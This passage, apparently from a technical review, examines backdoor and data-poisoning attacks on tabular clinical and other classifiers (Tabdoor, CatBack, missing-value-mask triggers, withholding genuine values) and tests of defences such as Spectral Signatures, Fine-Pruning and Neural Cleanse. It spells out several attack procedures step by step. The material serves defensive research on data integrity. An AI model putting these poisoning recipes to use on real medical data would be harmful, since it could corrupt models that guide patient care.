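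Some attackers use a different trigger for every image, so there is no single trigger to reconstruct. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, a defence designed for this case, which measures which neurons are active together. If v lists the activations in a layer, the Gram matrix G = vvᵀ contains the product of every pair of activations. Beatrix also computes this matrix with the activations raised to higher powers, which gives more weight to strong activations. The defender learns the normal range of each entry from about 30 clean images per class and flags inputs that fall far outside it. A second stage measures how much the flagged and unflagged inputs in each class differ, and compares the classes to identify the attacker's target.

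On image datasets with 10 to 100 classes, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% against these varying triggers, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. It relies on poison disturbing the usual correlations between activations. Such a disturbance is plausible for patient 1. Heart rate and lactate rise together in most of the invented table, but this patient's backdoored record combines a heart rate of 80 with a lactate of 6.1. However, a genuine patient on beta-blockers, which slow the heart, could have the same combination.

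### Tabdoor: a promising result on tidy tables

Pleiter and colleagues, who developed the Tabdoor attack, were among the first to adapt these defences to tables. They attacked three neural networks designed for tabular data (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), as well as DeepFM, a network that combines pairs of columns, and XGBoost. Their main datasets were CovType (581,000 forest plots in seven classes), HIGGS (11 million particle-physics events in two classes), LOAN (589,000 loans in two classes) and SDSS (100,000 astronomical objects in three classes).

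Besides the in-range trigger described earlier, they used an out-of-range trigger, which sets a column to its maximum value plus 10% of its range. A simple range check would catch this trigger.

Pleiter and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures by scoring rows from the 64 activations that feed TabNet's final layer and plotting the scores of clean and poisoned rows. In most cases the poisoned rows formed a separate group. The separation was clear for out-of-range triggers and weaker for the in-range trigger on CovType. They judged success from the plots and did not report what share of the poisoned rows a defender would remove or whether the backdoor would survive retraining.

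On HIGGS, the scores of rows with the in-range trigger overlapped with those of clean rows. The trigger values already led an unpoisoned model to predict the target class most of the time, so the network could mostly fit the poisoned rows without representing them differently. The same could easily happen with hospital data, where a normal heart rate and temperature already suggest survival. A trigger made of such values and aimed at "survives" resembles the HIGGS case more than the cases where the defence worked.

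The size of the target class may also have made the defence look more effective on CovType. Pleiter and colleagues targeted a rare class, with 6,075 of roughly 370,000 training rows. A poisoning rate of 1% adds about 3,700 rows to that class, making 38% of it poison. If 88.5% of the 21,139 intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III mortality data survive and the attacker targets "survives", the same rate adds 211 poisoned rows to some 18,700 genuine survivors, a share of 1.1%. By the variance formula above, poison at the same distance would stand out about 20 times less. An attacker who targeted "dies" would be easier to catch, since that class is smaller.

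Pleiter and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which did even better. It used the same three columns but set each one to its most common value within the target class instead of its most common value overall. Spectral Signatures then mostly failed to separate the poisoned rows. On CovType, the poisoned rows still formed a distinct group, but so did some rows in an unpoisoned class, so a defender would not know which group to delete.

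Fine-Pruning looked better at first. Pleiter and colleagues tested it on an FT-Transformer trained on CovType, with a trigger in a single column:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After further training on clean rows | 92.1% | 4.2% |

To nearly eliminate the backdoor, the researchers had to remove half the neurons in the layers they pruned, and accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points. Accuracy began to fall as soon as pruning started, while attack success held steady until about 20% of the neurons had been removed. This suggests that the backdoor shared neurons with the ordinary task, contrary to the assumption behind Fine-Pruning.

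Two other features of the test favoured the defender. Pleiter and colleagues could measure attack success and stop pruning once it had collapsed, whereas a real defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure this. They also used 20,000 clean rows for the further training and its validation. To get that many, a hospital with a cohort the size of the MIMIC-III mortality data would need to verify nearly every patient's record, and could then train a new model on the verified rows instead.

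They also tried a simple version of the trigger search behind Neural Cleanse, testing every plausible value of each column. On CovType, even a clean model predicted the same class for every plot when elevation was set high. In a backdoored model, the search found the real trigger, but it also found other elevations at which the model assigned every plot to a different class, which would look like a second backdoor. These false signs did not appear when the trigger used slope, a less important column. Triggers that used two columns were harder to find, because the search was likely to settle first on a single influential column.

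Some image defences search for small changes that alter a model's prediction for every image. Such a change is suspicious because no single pixel determines what a photograph shows. In a clinical table, however, one field can legitimately outweigh the rest. Setting lactate to 20 mmol/L might make an unpoisoned model predict death for nearly every patient, and the search would wrongly flag that value as a trigger.

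### CatBack: one shift across every column

Tabdoor's in-range trigger, which uses only numerical columns, succeeded at most 19% of the time when Tajalli and colleagues ran it on ACI, the census table, at a poisoning rate of 2%. Their own attack, CatBack, succeeded at least 93% of the time on the same table and models.

CatBack can also alter categories, because it first turns them into numbers according to how common they are:

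r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of rows in a category and c_max is the number in the most common one. Suppose a table has 600 emergency admissions, 300 planned ones and 100 transfers. Their codes are 0, 0.50 and 0.83. A shift of 0.5 turns an emergency admission into a planned one. The same shift would move a planned admission to 1.0, which is above the highest code, so the attack reduces it to 0.83, a transfer. One shift can therefore produce different values in different rows, all of them valid. The attacker converts the codes back to categories before releasing the table.

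To find the shift, the attacker trains a model on clean data and adjusts the shift until that model tends to predict the target class, subject to the penalty on uncommon values described in the previous section. The shift may therefore change predictions even if nobody poisons the training data, and removing a backdoor can't prevent that. Tajalli and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned model predicts the target class on shifted rows, so it is hard to tell how much of the reported success is due to the backdoor.

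The researchers gave Spectral Signatures the true poisoning rate and deleted 1.5 times as many rows as had been poisoned. Even in the conditions they considered worst for the attacker, the defence failed in more than 75% of cases. It did best on BM, the smallest of the five tables, which has 11,162 rows of bank-marketing data.

Tajalli and colleagues conclude that CatBack is stealthier than Tabdoor. That may be right, but the comparison on CovType isn't fair. Their reported target was the most common class, with 49% of the rows, so a poisoning rate of 2% amounts to about 4% of that class. At the same rate, Tabdoor's poisoned rows would outnumber the genuine rows in its rare target class.

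The defence's settings may also have been poor. Tajalli and colleagues reused those from the original image research. Le and colleagues examined the same practice in research on models of computer code by varying the number of directions, the network supplying the representations and the share of rows deleted. In two-thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one scenario, the attack succeeded every time under the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time under better ones. Nobody has done a comparable search for tables, and even with one, a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble choosing the right settings.

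For Fine-Pruning, Tajalli and colleagues removed up to 90% of the neurons in the layers they pruned. The table below gives the attack success rate after pruning and further training. The second column roughly estimates how often a model would predict the target class without a backdoor.

| Dataset | Target's share of rows | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI (census) | 24% | 84% | 25% |
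| BM (bank marketing) | 47% | 100% | 23% |
| Credit Card (fraud) | 0.2% | 91% | 0.2% |
| HIGGS | 53% | 78% | 64% |
| CovType | 49% | 66% | 99% |

Fine-Pruning's results depended heavily on the model. It seems to have removed the backdoor from FT-Transformer on three of the four two-class tables, while SAINT kept most of its backdoor on nearly every table. The 64% on HIGGS is ambiguous because more than half the rows already belong to the target class. Fine-Pruning clearly failed on CovType, where FT-Transformer's clean accuracy fell to 79% and the backdoor survived.

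The fraud table is the most similar to clinical data with a rare outcome. After pruning, FT-Transformer was 99.95% accurate on it. A model that never predicted fraud would score about 99.8%, so the pruned model must still have caught much of the fraud. This is encouraging, but it is one result on bank data.

In the test on Google's Vertex AI described in the previous section, clean accuracy on the five tables changed by between −0.3 and +1.7 percentage points after poisoning, and it rose on three of them. A customer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. Google doesn't publish the details of the service's defences, so the test can't show which method failed.

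### Why the score is always 0.67 with two classes

Neural Cleanse and Beatrix did not detect CatBack in a single test. Most of those tests could not have had any other result.

Both defences give each class a number, s. In Neural Cleanse it is the size of the smallest trigger found for the class, and in Beatrix it is the difference between the flagged and unflagged inputs. Both then calculate

score = |s − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

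where M is the median of s across classes and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of |s − M|. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its score exceeds 2 and its trigger is unusually small. Beatrix flags a class if its score reaches e², about 7.4.

Suppose there are only two classes, with values a and b. The median is halfway between them, so each value lies |a − b|/2 from it, and the median deviation is also |a − b|/2. The score divides each value's deviation by 1.4826 times the median deviation, so |a − b|/2 cancels and each class scores 1/1.4826, or 0.6745.

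For example, suppose Neural Cleanse needs to overwrite 2 columns to make a model predict "survives" and 12 to make it predict "dies". The median is 7, both deviations are 5, and the score is 5 / (1.4826 × 5) = 0.6745. If the second trigger needed 1,000 columns, the score would be the same. (If the two sizes were equal, the formula would divide zero by zero.)

Four of CatBack's five main datasets have two classes, and with two classes the Neural Cleanse formula always gives a score of 0.6745. Tajalli and colleagues report 24 scores for these datasets, half from backdoored models and half from clean ones. One score is 0.37, and the other 23 lie between 0.66 and 0.69. Their small differences from 0.6745 presumably come from details of the code.

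For Beatrix, Tajalli and colleagues report the natural logarithm of the score, and the logarithm of 0.6745 is −0.3938. Eleven of the 12 two-class results match this to within 0.0001. The other, −9.2103, is the logarithm of 0.0001, which looks like a minimum the software substitutes for zero. The researchers interpreted both sets of scores as evidence that CatBack is hard to detect, but an obvious trigger would have produced the same numbers.

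Pleiter and colleagues had already noted that Neural Cleanse fails with two classes. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) names disease diagnosis as a field where such methods do not apply, because two classes provide too few numbers to establish what is normal.

Only the results on CovType, which has seven classes, say anything about whether these two scores can detect CatBack:

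| Model | Neural Cleanse, backdoored (threshold 2) | Neural Cleanse, clean | Beatrix, backdoored (log score, threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.003 | 0.009 | −0.39 |
| SAINT | 1.52 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| TabNet | 0.005 | 1.91 | 0.11 |

Neural Cleanse failed on TabNet, giving the clean model a much higher score than the backdoored one. CatBack's shift can affect many columns at once, so the target class may not have the unusually small trigger that Neural Cleanse looks for. These results come from one forest table and one target class, so they are weak support for any general claim about tabular data.

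Many clinical models predict a yes-or-no outcome such as death, readmission or sepsis. The Neural Cleanse score for these models is always 0.67, so a vendor can't use it as evidence that a model is safe. A third outcome makes higher scores possible but not dependable. Trigger sizes of 2, 10 and 11 give the first class a score of 5.4, but sizes of 2, 10 and 18 give it a score of 0.67, although the suspicious trigger is the same size.

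Beatrix's first stage doesn't have this flaw, because it compares each input with clean examples from its own class. Tajalli and colleagues report only the comparison between classes, so it is unknown whether the first stage would work on tables.

Xiang and colleagues propose a replacement that judges each class separately. For a given input, the defender finds the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, then checks whether that change also flips other inputs from the same class. In a backdoored model the trigger should flip nearly all of them, whereas in a clean model most changes should work only on the input they came from. The expected share of successful transfers is

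ET = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

where P_both is the probability that, for two random inputs, each one's change flips the other, and P_neither is the probability that neither does. A value above ½ indicates a backdoor. The threshold is the same for any dataset, and the method needs only a small clean sample. It worked well on six image datasets.

The method's main assumption may not hold for simple clinical models. In a logistic regression, the smallest change that flips a prediction points in the same direction for every patient. A change large enough to flip the prediction for a patient far from the decision boundary also flips it for one who is closer, but the reverse is not true. Exactly one of the two transfers therefore succeeds, so P_both and P_neither are both zero and ET is ½. In practice, the search overshoots a little, which would push a clean model just over the threshold. A hospital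 could try a higher threshold, but somebody would first have to test the method on clinical tables.

### Tree ensembles have no layer to inspect

Most of these methods cannot be applied directly to XGBoost and similar models, which are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree puts a row through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether lactate is above 4, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. It has no neurons to prune and no layer of activations for Spectral Signatures or Beatrix to examine.

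Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to tree-based models because its search follows the slope of the model's output as the input changes. A tree's output stays flat until a value crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. A defender can still try values one at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of columns.

Available software has the same limits. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, the Spectral Signatures detector and another that groups rows by their activations accept only neural networks. Two others accept any classifier. One compares sources of data, and the other rejects rows that make the model perform worse, so it is unlikely to catch a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

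XGBoost's trees don't provide a useful gradient for optimising CatBack's shift, so Tajalli and colleagues optimised it on TabNet and then used it to poison XGBoost's training data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every table tested.

A hospital could use a neural network in the same way to defend its data. It would train the network on its table, use Spectral Signatures to delete suspicious rows, and fit XGBoost to the rest. This would help only if the network learned the same backdoor and represented poisoned rows differently from clean ones. Neither Pleiter and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues tried this.

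### Redesigning a defence for security tables

Computer security is a closer match for clinical work than images are. Its models often use tables with hundreds of columns, its labels are usually binary, and its experts are expensive. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues mention a 2021 attempt to adapt image defences to malware classifiers. Those defences were ineffective when applied to the columns themselves instead of a network's internal representation.

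Severi and colleagues then tested the defences on a small neural network that did have such a representation. The model used statistics on network traffic to classify it as benign or as coming from an infected computer. In their clean-label attack, the attacker added a trigger to benign rows so that malicious traffic carrying it would later pass as benign. The table below shows how many poisoned rows Spectral Signatures found, averaged over five trials. The chance figures assume that the poisoning rate applies to the rows searched.

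| Rows removed | Found at 0.5% poisoning | Expected by chance | Found at 5% poisoning | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 1 | 13.0 | 10 |
| 600 | 2.8 | 3 | 31.4 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 5 | 54.4 | 50 |

Spectral Signatures did little better than deleting rows at random. SPECTRE refines it by first rescaling the representations using estimates that resist outliers. It found 32 poisoned rows among 400 at the higher rate, where chance would give 20, but it often failed to finish. Activation clustering, which splits the rows into two groups by their activations, never identified the poison. Severi and colleagues suggest that small, fully connected networks form different kinds of representation from the large networks used for images. If so, the defences may also do badly on the small networks that a hospital might train.

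They also tried Selective Amnesia, which trains the network on random wrong labels until it loses both the task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again from clean data. With a clean set equal to 5% of the data, attack success fell from 65% to 30%. Even a 10% clean set did not remove the backdoor completely.

Their own defence works on the table before training, so it suits any model:

1. Fit a decision tree and keep only the columns it finds most useful. In the tests, this reduced about 1,100 columns to 4.
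2. Group the benign rows into clusters according to how densely they are packed in those columns.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious rows.
4. Add the clusters that this model fits best, train again, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in the training set.
5. Discard the remaining clusters, or overwrite their most important columns with values drawn from rows already accepted as clean.

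With gradient-boosted trees, the same family as XGBoost, the undefended attack succeeded between 51% and 88% of the time. Discarding the suspicious clusters reduced this to between 0% and 6.5%, and overwriting them reduced it to between 0% and 11%. The models kept F1 scores of 86% to 97% after discarding and 91% to 95% after overwriting. The neural network's F1 scores were much lower, at 46% to 65% after discarding. When the attack used a stealthier trigger, generated to preserve the relationships between columns, 31% to 65% of the poisoned rows remained in the accepted data, although that attack was also less effective.

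A defence designed for tables can work on tree ensembles without data known to be clean. It does this by making narrower assumptions about the attacker: that the trigger lies in the most important columns, that only benign rows contain poison, and that the largest cluster is mostly genuine.

A hospital could not easily rely on these defences. Someone who can edit outcomes can poison either class, so no group of rows could be assumed clean at the start. The last fifth of the clusters might consist of patients with rare conditions. Discarding them would remove the model's only examples of those conditions, and overwriting their lactate or blood pressure with other patients' values would teach it false relationships.

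Severi and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but do not test any. They suggest that an attacker could place poisoned rows in the largest cluster, which the procedure accepts from the start. They consider this difficult, and write that no existing attack deliberately aims for the densest parts of the data. CatBack comes close to doing this, since its penalty pulls poisoned rows towards each column's most common value, and Tabdoor's in-range trigger uses such values directly.

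## What happens when fields are missing?

The triggers described so far are values written into a table. Clinical records also contain many empty fields, and an attacker can use a pattern of gaps as a trigger, or withhold genuine results so that a model learns the wrong relationship. Most models need complete rows, so a hospital usually fills the gaps before it runs any filter.

### Three kinds of missingness

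Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness. In the table below, x is a patient's full set of values, x_obs is the part that staff recorded, and r is the missingness mask, with a 1 for each recorded field and a 0 for each empty one.

| Kind | What the gaps depend on | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient: P(r \| x) = P(r) | A porter drops a tube of blood |
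| Missing at random | Recorded values only: P(r \| x) = P(r \| x_obs) | Staff measure lactate only if the recorded heart rate is above 100 |
| Missing not at random | The missing values themselves, even after allowing for the recorded ones | A doctor skips the lactate test because the patient looks well, and nobody records how the patient looked |

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps in that example follow a strict rule. The term applies because the analyst can see everything the rule depends on and can correct for it. When values are missing not at random, standard imputation gives biased results.

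An analyst generally can't tell from the table whether values are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values themselves. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) cites a handbook's claim that 99% of analysts assume, directly or indirectly, that their data are missing at random. In health records, however, data are mostly missing not at random.

Gaps are rarely haphazard even outside medicine. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables and tried to predict from the other columns which entries were missing. They achieved an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the columns. (This may overstate the pattern, since always guessing "missing" gives an F1 score of 0.97 for a column that is 95% empty.)

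### Why models use the mask

A test order is itself evidence about the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), Agniel, Kohane and Weber studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests.

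For example, Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm had higher survival rates even when their counts were abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%), because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

Many clinical models therefore receive the mask as extra columns. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) compares the same type of neural network trained with and without the mask, using 48,336 intensive-care records. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

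| Prediction | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Stay of more or less than 3 days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis at any point in the stay | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The mask helped most with predicting length of stay. For predicting deaths, the gain was small and the two confidence intervals overlapped. In the hourly predictions, the mask led to earlier detection but more false alarms, and the model did slightly better without it.

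### What a filter receives

Suppose an attacker changes patient 4's outcome in the invented table to "survived" and deletes the lactate result of 7.4 mmol/L. The hospital fills the gap with the average recorded lactate, say 1.8, and scales the columns as in the earlier filter example.

| Stage | Heart rate | Lactate | Weight | Lactate mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row as recorded | 124 | (empty) | 64 | 0 |
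| After imputation | 124 | 1.8 | 64 | 0 |
| After scaling, relative to survivors' centre | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Input to the filter | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | (left out) |
| Input to the model | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |

By deleting the lactate result, a single true value, the attacker removes most of the evidence that the row's outcome is false. With the result in place, the row had a slab score of 8, so the filter deleted the row. Without it, the slab score is |2 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−2)|, or 2.4, well below the limit of 6, and the sphere score falls from 3.7 to 2.2.

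In general, the filter receives only the completed row x̂ = r · x + (1 − r) · c, where the mask r marks which fields are present and c contains the fill-in values. The model receives both x̂ and r. If two records have the same completed values but different missing fields, the filter must give them the same score. In the MIMIC-III mortality data, the model would learn from 816 values and 816 mask entries, but the filter would check only the values.

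Filling empty cells with column averages also pulls incomplete rows towards the centre of the data. If the columns are standardised, a filled cell adds nothing to the row's squared distance from the overall average. A row with 57% of its cells empty therefore has roughly 43% of a complete row's squared distance, or about two-thirds of the distance. As a result, a filter that removes the rows farthest from the average will tend to delete the patients with the most complete records.

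Patients with the most complete records are often the sickest. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients whose illness was a constant threat to life had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

With some filters, filling a gap with the column's average can make a row look anomalous. *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (Dietterich and Zemicheal, 2018) gives an example with two strongly correlated columns, where a row has −3.2 in one and a gap in the other. Filling the gap with the column's average, −1.20, produces a rare combination, so a density-based detector gives the row a high anomaly score. A value predicted from the other column, −2.31, looks much more normal. Similarly, an average systolic blood pressure would look odd beside a very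 low diastolic one.

For Isolation Forest, Dietterich and Zemicheal recommend leaving missing fields empty. When a tree tests an empty field, the row goes down both branches, and the filter averages the results, weighting each by the share of training rows that took that branch. This avoids invented values, but the score still doesn't depend on whether the pattern of gaps is unusual. They tested the method only on values missing completely at random.

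A hospital could instead drop incomplete rows, but it might have few rows left. If each of 20 fields were independently empty for 10% of patients, 12% of patients would have complete records. Cesare and Were (2022), in *A multi-step approach to managing missing data*, describe 530,812 clinic visits by women with HIV in western Kenya. About 93% of the 84 variables had missing values, and the CD4 count, a measure of immune function, was missing from 84.9% of visits. Requiring a CD4 count would leave about 80,000 visits.

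Dropping rows can also help an attacker. If poisoned rows make up 1% of such a table and all have a CD4 count, their share rises to about 6% once the incomplete visits are dropped.

### A backdoor made of empty fields

In their 2022 attack, Joe and colleagues used the missing-value mask itself as the trigger. They again used the MIMIC-III mortality data, with its grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements. They filled each gap with the patient's previous reading or, if there was none, a default such as 59 for diastolic blood pressure.

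The attacker poisons a record as follows:

1. Generate a trigger mask, a 48-by-17 grid of ones and zeros.
2. Where the trigger mask has a 0 and the patient has a reading, erase the reading.
3. Where the trigger mask has a 1 and the patient has no reading, enter the value that imputation would have supplied, as though somebody had measured it.
4. Reverse the outcome, convert the grid back into an ordinary record, and return it to the training data.

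To activate the backdoor later, the attacker applies the same mask to a new patient's record. The readings added in step 3 barely change the completed table because they match what imputation would have filled in. Erasing a reading changes the table only by the difference between that reading and the earlier one carried forward to replace it.

Gaps in intensive-care data follow typical patterns, so a random mask (a record of which values are missing) would look wrong even with the right proportion of gaps. Joe and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder on genuine masks. One half of this neural network compresses each mask into a short list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the mask from the list. Training also makes the lists follow a bell curve, so the attacker can draw a new list at random from that curve and use the second half to turn it into a plausible mask.

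The researchers attacked four models: a linear model, a simple neural network, and two recurrent networks, which process the hours in order. They repeated each experiment ten times, each with a new mask. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, or at most 85 patients, the linear model gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time. Their earlier noise-based attack needed a rate of 3% to do as well, partly because it could alter only cells that contained a reading.

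At a poisoning rate of 2%, the trigger reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 0.45, leaving the models below the 0.115 expected from random guessing. Raising the rate to 5% made little further difference. On untampered records, the area fell by only about 0.01 on average.

The attack became easier to notice when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data to make the model classify patients who would die as survivors. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died, so the attacker had to mislabel more than a third of the deaths, and the model performed worse on clean records.

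Joe and colleagues also targeted the attack at patients weighing more than 80 kg. They gave some lighter patients the same mask but left their outcomes correct, which taught the models to respond to the trigger mainly in heavier patients. A filter that checks for wrong outcomes would not flag these extra rows.

The study tested no poisoning defence. Its evidence that the attack was hard to detect was the small effect on clean records, calibration and mask similarity. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed death rates. The calibration curves for the poisoned and clean models never differed by more than 0.04.

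Joe and colleagues measured similarity by comparing masks in pairs. Of the pairs that combined a generated mask with a genuine one, 45% were more alike than the median pair of genuine masks. The figure would have been about 50% if the generated masks had been genuine, so the imitation was good. However, pairwise comparisons don't detect repetition, which may be the most suspicious feature of the attack. The researchers appear to have used a single trigger mask throughout each trial, so the same arrangement of 816 cells would recur in dozens or hundreds of records.

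The attack would also be hard to carry out at the bedside, because the attacker must control which readings appear over a patient's first 48 hours. Someone with access to the database could do it more easily. A trigger made of two or three empty fields would be more practical, but Joe and colleagues did not test one.

No later study seems to have tested a defence against this attack. Pleiter and colleagues cite it, but they tested their defences on triggers made of values.

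### Withholding genuine values

An attacker can also corrupt a model by withholding true values rather than entering false ones. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023), in *Deception by Omission*, call this adversarial missingness. They consider data in which each sensor digitally signs its readings, so nobody can alter or invent a reading without detection, but the attacker can still choose which readings to pass on.

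In the invented table, patients 1 and 4 died, with lactate levels of 6.1 and 7.4 mmol/L. With the full data, the line predicting death from lactate has a slope of 0.19 per mmol/L. The attacker could withhold both results, leaving only the survivors' values of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.3. If the hospital then drops incomplete rows, no deaths remain and the slope is zero. If it instead fills the gaps with the average of the remaining values, 1.7, the slope is also zero, because both patients who died now have exactly average lactate.

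Including the mask would teach the model another misleading pattern, that a missing lactate result predicts death. Two of the three patients without a result died, while all three with one survived.

In larger tables, an attacker can optimise which values to hide. When the analyst drops incomplete rows, the model's parameters θ approximately maximise

(1/N) Σ P(complete | z_i) · J(z_i; θ)

where N is the number of rows, z_i is the i-th row and J measures how well the model fits it. By deciding how likely each row is to stay complete, the attacker decides how much weight it gets. Koyuncu and colleagues train a neural network to choose these probabilities so that the model moves towards the attacker's target while few values go missing.

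The 2023 experiments targeted algorithms that infer which variables cause which. In a simulation with three variables, hiding 27% of the values removed a real causal link from the results every time, while hiding the same share at random never did. On a real biological dataset with 853 samples, hiding about 14% of the values succeeded between 70% and 100% of the time, depending on the algorithm, though random gaps worked just as well against one of them.

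In 2024, Koyuncu and colleagues extended the method to linear and logistic regression. They tried to make an important predictor look irrelevant, with a p-value above 0.05, in four tables on house prices, wine quality, credit and diabetes. The attack always succeeded when the attacker knew how the analyst handled missing data, while random gaps in the same column never had this effect. The attacker usually hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the column's values, although one attack required 40.2%. Gaps on this scale might attract little attention in intensive-care data.

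The attacker deliberately kept the model's predictions close to the originals. In a two-variable illustration, hiding one variable for 8.4% of the points reduced accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.1%, but raised that variable's p-value to 0.69. The immediate danger is therefore more to research conclusions, such as whether a drug affects survival, than to predictions for individual patients.

Other patterns of missing data can damage predictions. SAVAGE, a program by Zhu and colleagues, searches for the most harmful realistic errors, such as wages that are missing only for people without insurance. It tests the whole process, including imputation and data cleaning. Corrupting about 5% of the data reduced performance severely, and far more than random errors did, but the corruption included wrong labels and excluded rows as well as missing values. A hospital could use SAVAGE as a stress test to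 find out which gaps would harm its own model most.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

The table separates published tests from defences that are plausible but untested.

| Countermeasure | Against a missing-field backdoor | Against withheld values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the mask | Untested | No help, since the published attacks don't need a mask |
| Filter on the mask | Untested | Untested |
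| Hide extra values at random in training | Untested | Untested |
| Use more elaborate imputation | Little help if the model receives the mask | Tested, with mixed results |
| Discard rows that seem unhelpful | Untested | Tested on two non-clinical tables, with poor results |
| Compare gaps with order logs | Untested | Untested |

Joe and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the mask should weaken the backdoor, but some of the pattern may remain in the filled-in data. If the first few diastolic pressures are all exactly 59, for example, a model can learn that nobody measured them. XGBoost can accept empty fields directly and learns which branch to send them down, so gaps can influence its predictions without a separate mask. Some health-record models instead use a list of readings, each with a time, a variable and a value, as *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked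 Autoencoding* (2026) describes. Missing readings are left off the list, so there is no mask to remove.

Removing it reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. The results of Singh and colleagues suggest that a hospital would lose a good deal of accuracy in predicting length of stay, but little or none in hourly sepsis prediction.

A filter that examines the mask could start by looking for exact duplicates. Two patients are unlikely to share all 816 entries by chance unless their records are almost empty, so this check might have exposed the attack by Joe and colleagues with very little computation. An adaptive attacker could change a few dozen entries in each copy and probably keep most of the backdoor's effect. The defender would then have to look for near-duplicates, and might flag patients whose ward takes measurements on a fixed schedule. The method is also unsuitable for a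 table with one column per laboratory test, where thousands of patients may have had the same standard set of tests.

Hiding extra values at random during training might stop a small trigger. Suppose the trigger is two empty fields that are normally filled, and the hospital hides each value with 20% probability. About 4% of genuine records will then have both gaps. If 13.5% of patients died, about 0.5% of the training rows will be correctly labelled deaths with the trigger, slightly more than the attacker's poisoned rows, at 0.4%. With a three-field trigger, the correctly labelled deaths fall to 0.1%, fewer than the poisoned rows. A trigger spread over hundreds of cells would hardly be affected, and the hospital would lose a fifth of its measurements in each round of training.

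More elaborate imputation offers some protection against withheld values. Multiple imputation by chained equations repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others. It was the most robust method that Koyuncu and colleagues tested, but it still failed on the diabetes and credit tables.

An analyst could also fit the model with several imputation methods and compare the results. Attacks designed for average-value imputation failed against the other methods on the housing and wine tables, so differences between the results would have been a warning. Attacks designed for dropping incomplete rows carried over to other methods more often. Imputation also allows one altered value to change the fill-in values in many other rows, a drawback discussed later with certified defences.

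Koyuncu and colleagues also tested two methods that score each row by its usefulness for predicting a clean validation set, then discard the lowest-scoring rows. On the wine data, one of them failed even after discarding half the rows. On the housing data, the other made the hidden predictor significant again after discarding 30% of the rows, but the model's coefficients remained six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true values.

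Order logs would provide evidence from outside the table. If a lactate result is in the laboratory's system but missing from the training data, a person or a process removed it. A laboratory value with no matching order or sample may never have been measured. The backdoor of Joe and colleagues involves both kinds of change, so comparing the table with the logs could expose it where the logs are complete. However, many bedside readings, such as heart rate, have no individual orders.

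Comparing the record with a separate log of completed tests can reveal a missing reading, which signatures on the other readings can't do. Neither defence helps if a clinician creates the gap by deciding not to order the test, because the record and the log will then agree.

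## Can a defence tell poison from miscoded values?

Values that staff enter can be wrong, usually by accident. If a patient weighs 82 kg but the record says 70, the entry may be a typing error or part of a trigger, and the number is the same in both cases. A defence that uses only the table therefore has to rely on patterns in the data. Accidental errors often follow a simple rule, such as a missed decimal point, whereas an attacker chooses which rows to change.

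### Common errors and how often they occur

Many laboratory errors involve units. A glucose result is 18 times as large in mg/dL as in mmol/L, and a creatinine result is 11.312 times as large, according to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*. The paper's examples of faulty unit fields include misspellings and entries such as "??" and "77". *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* reports that missing or inconsistent units affect up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

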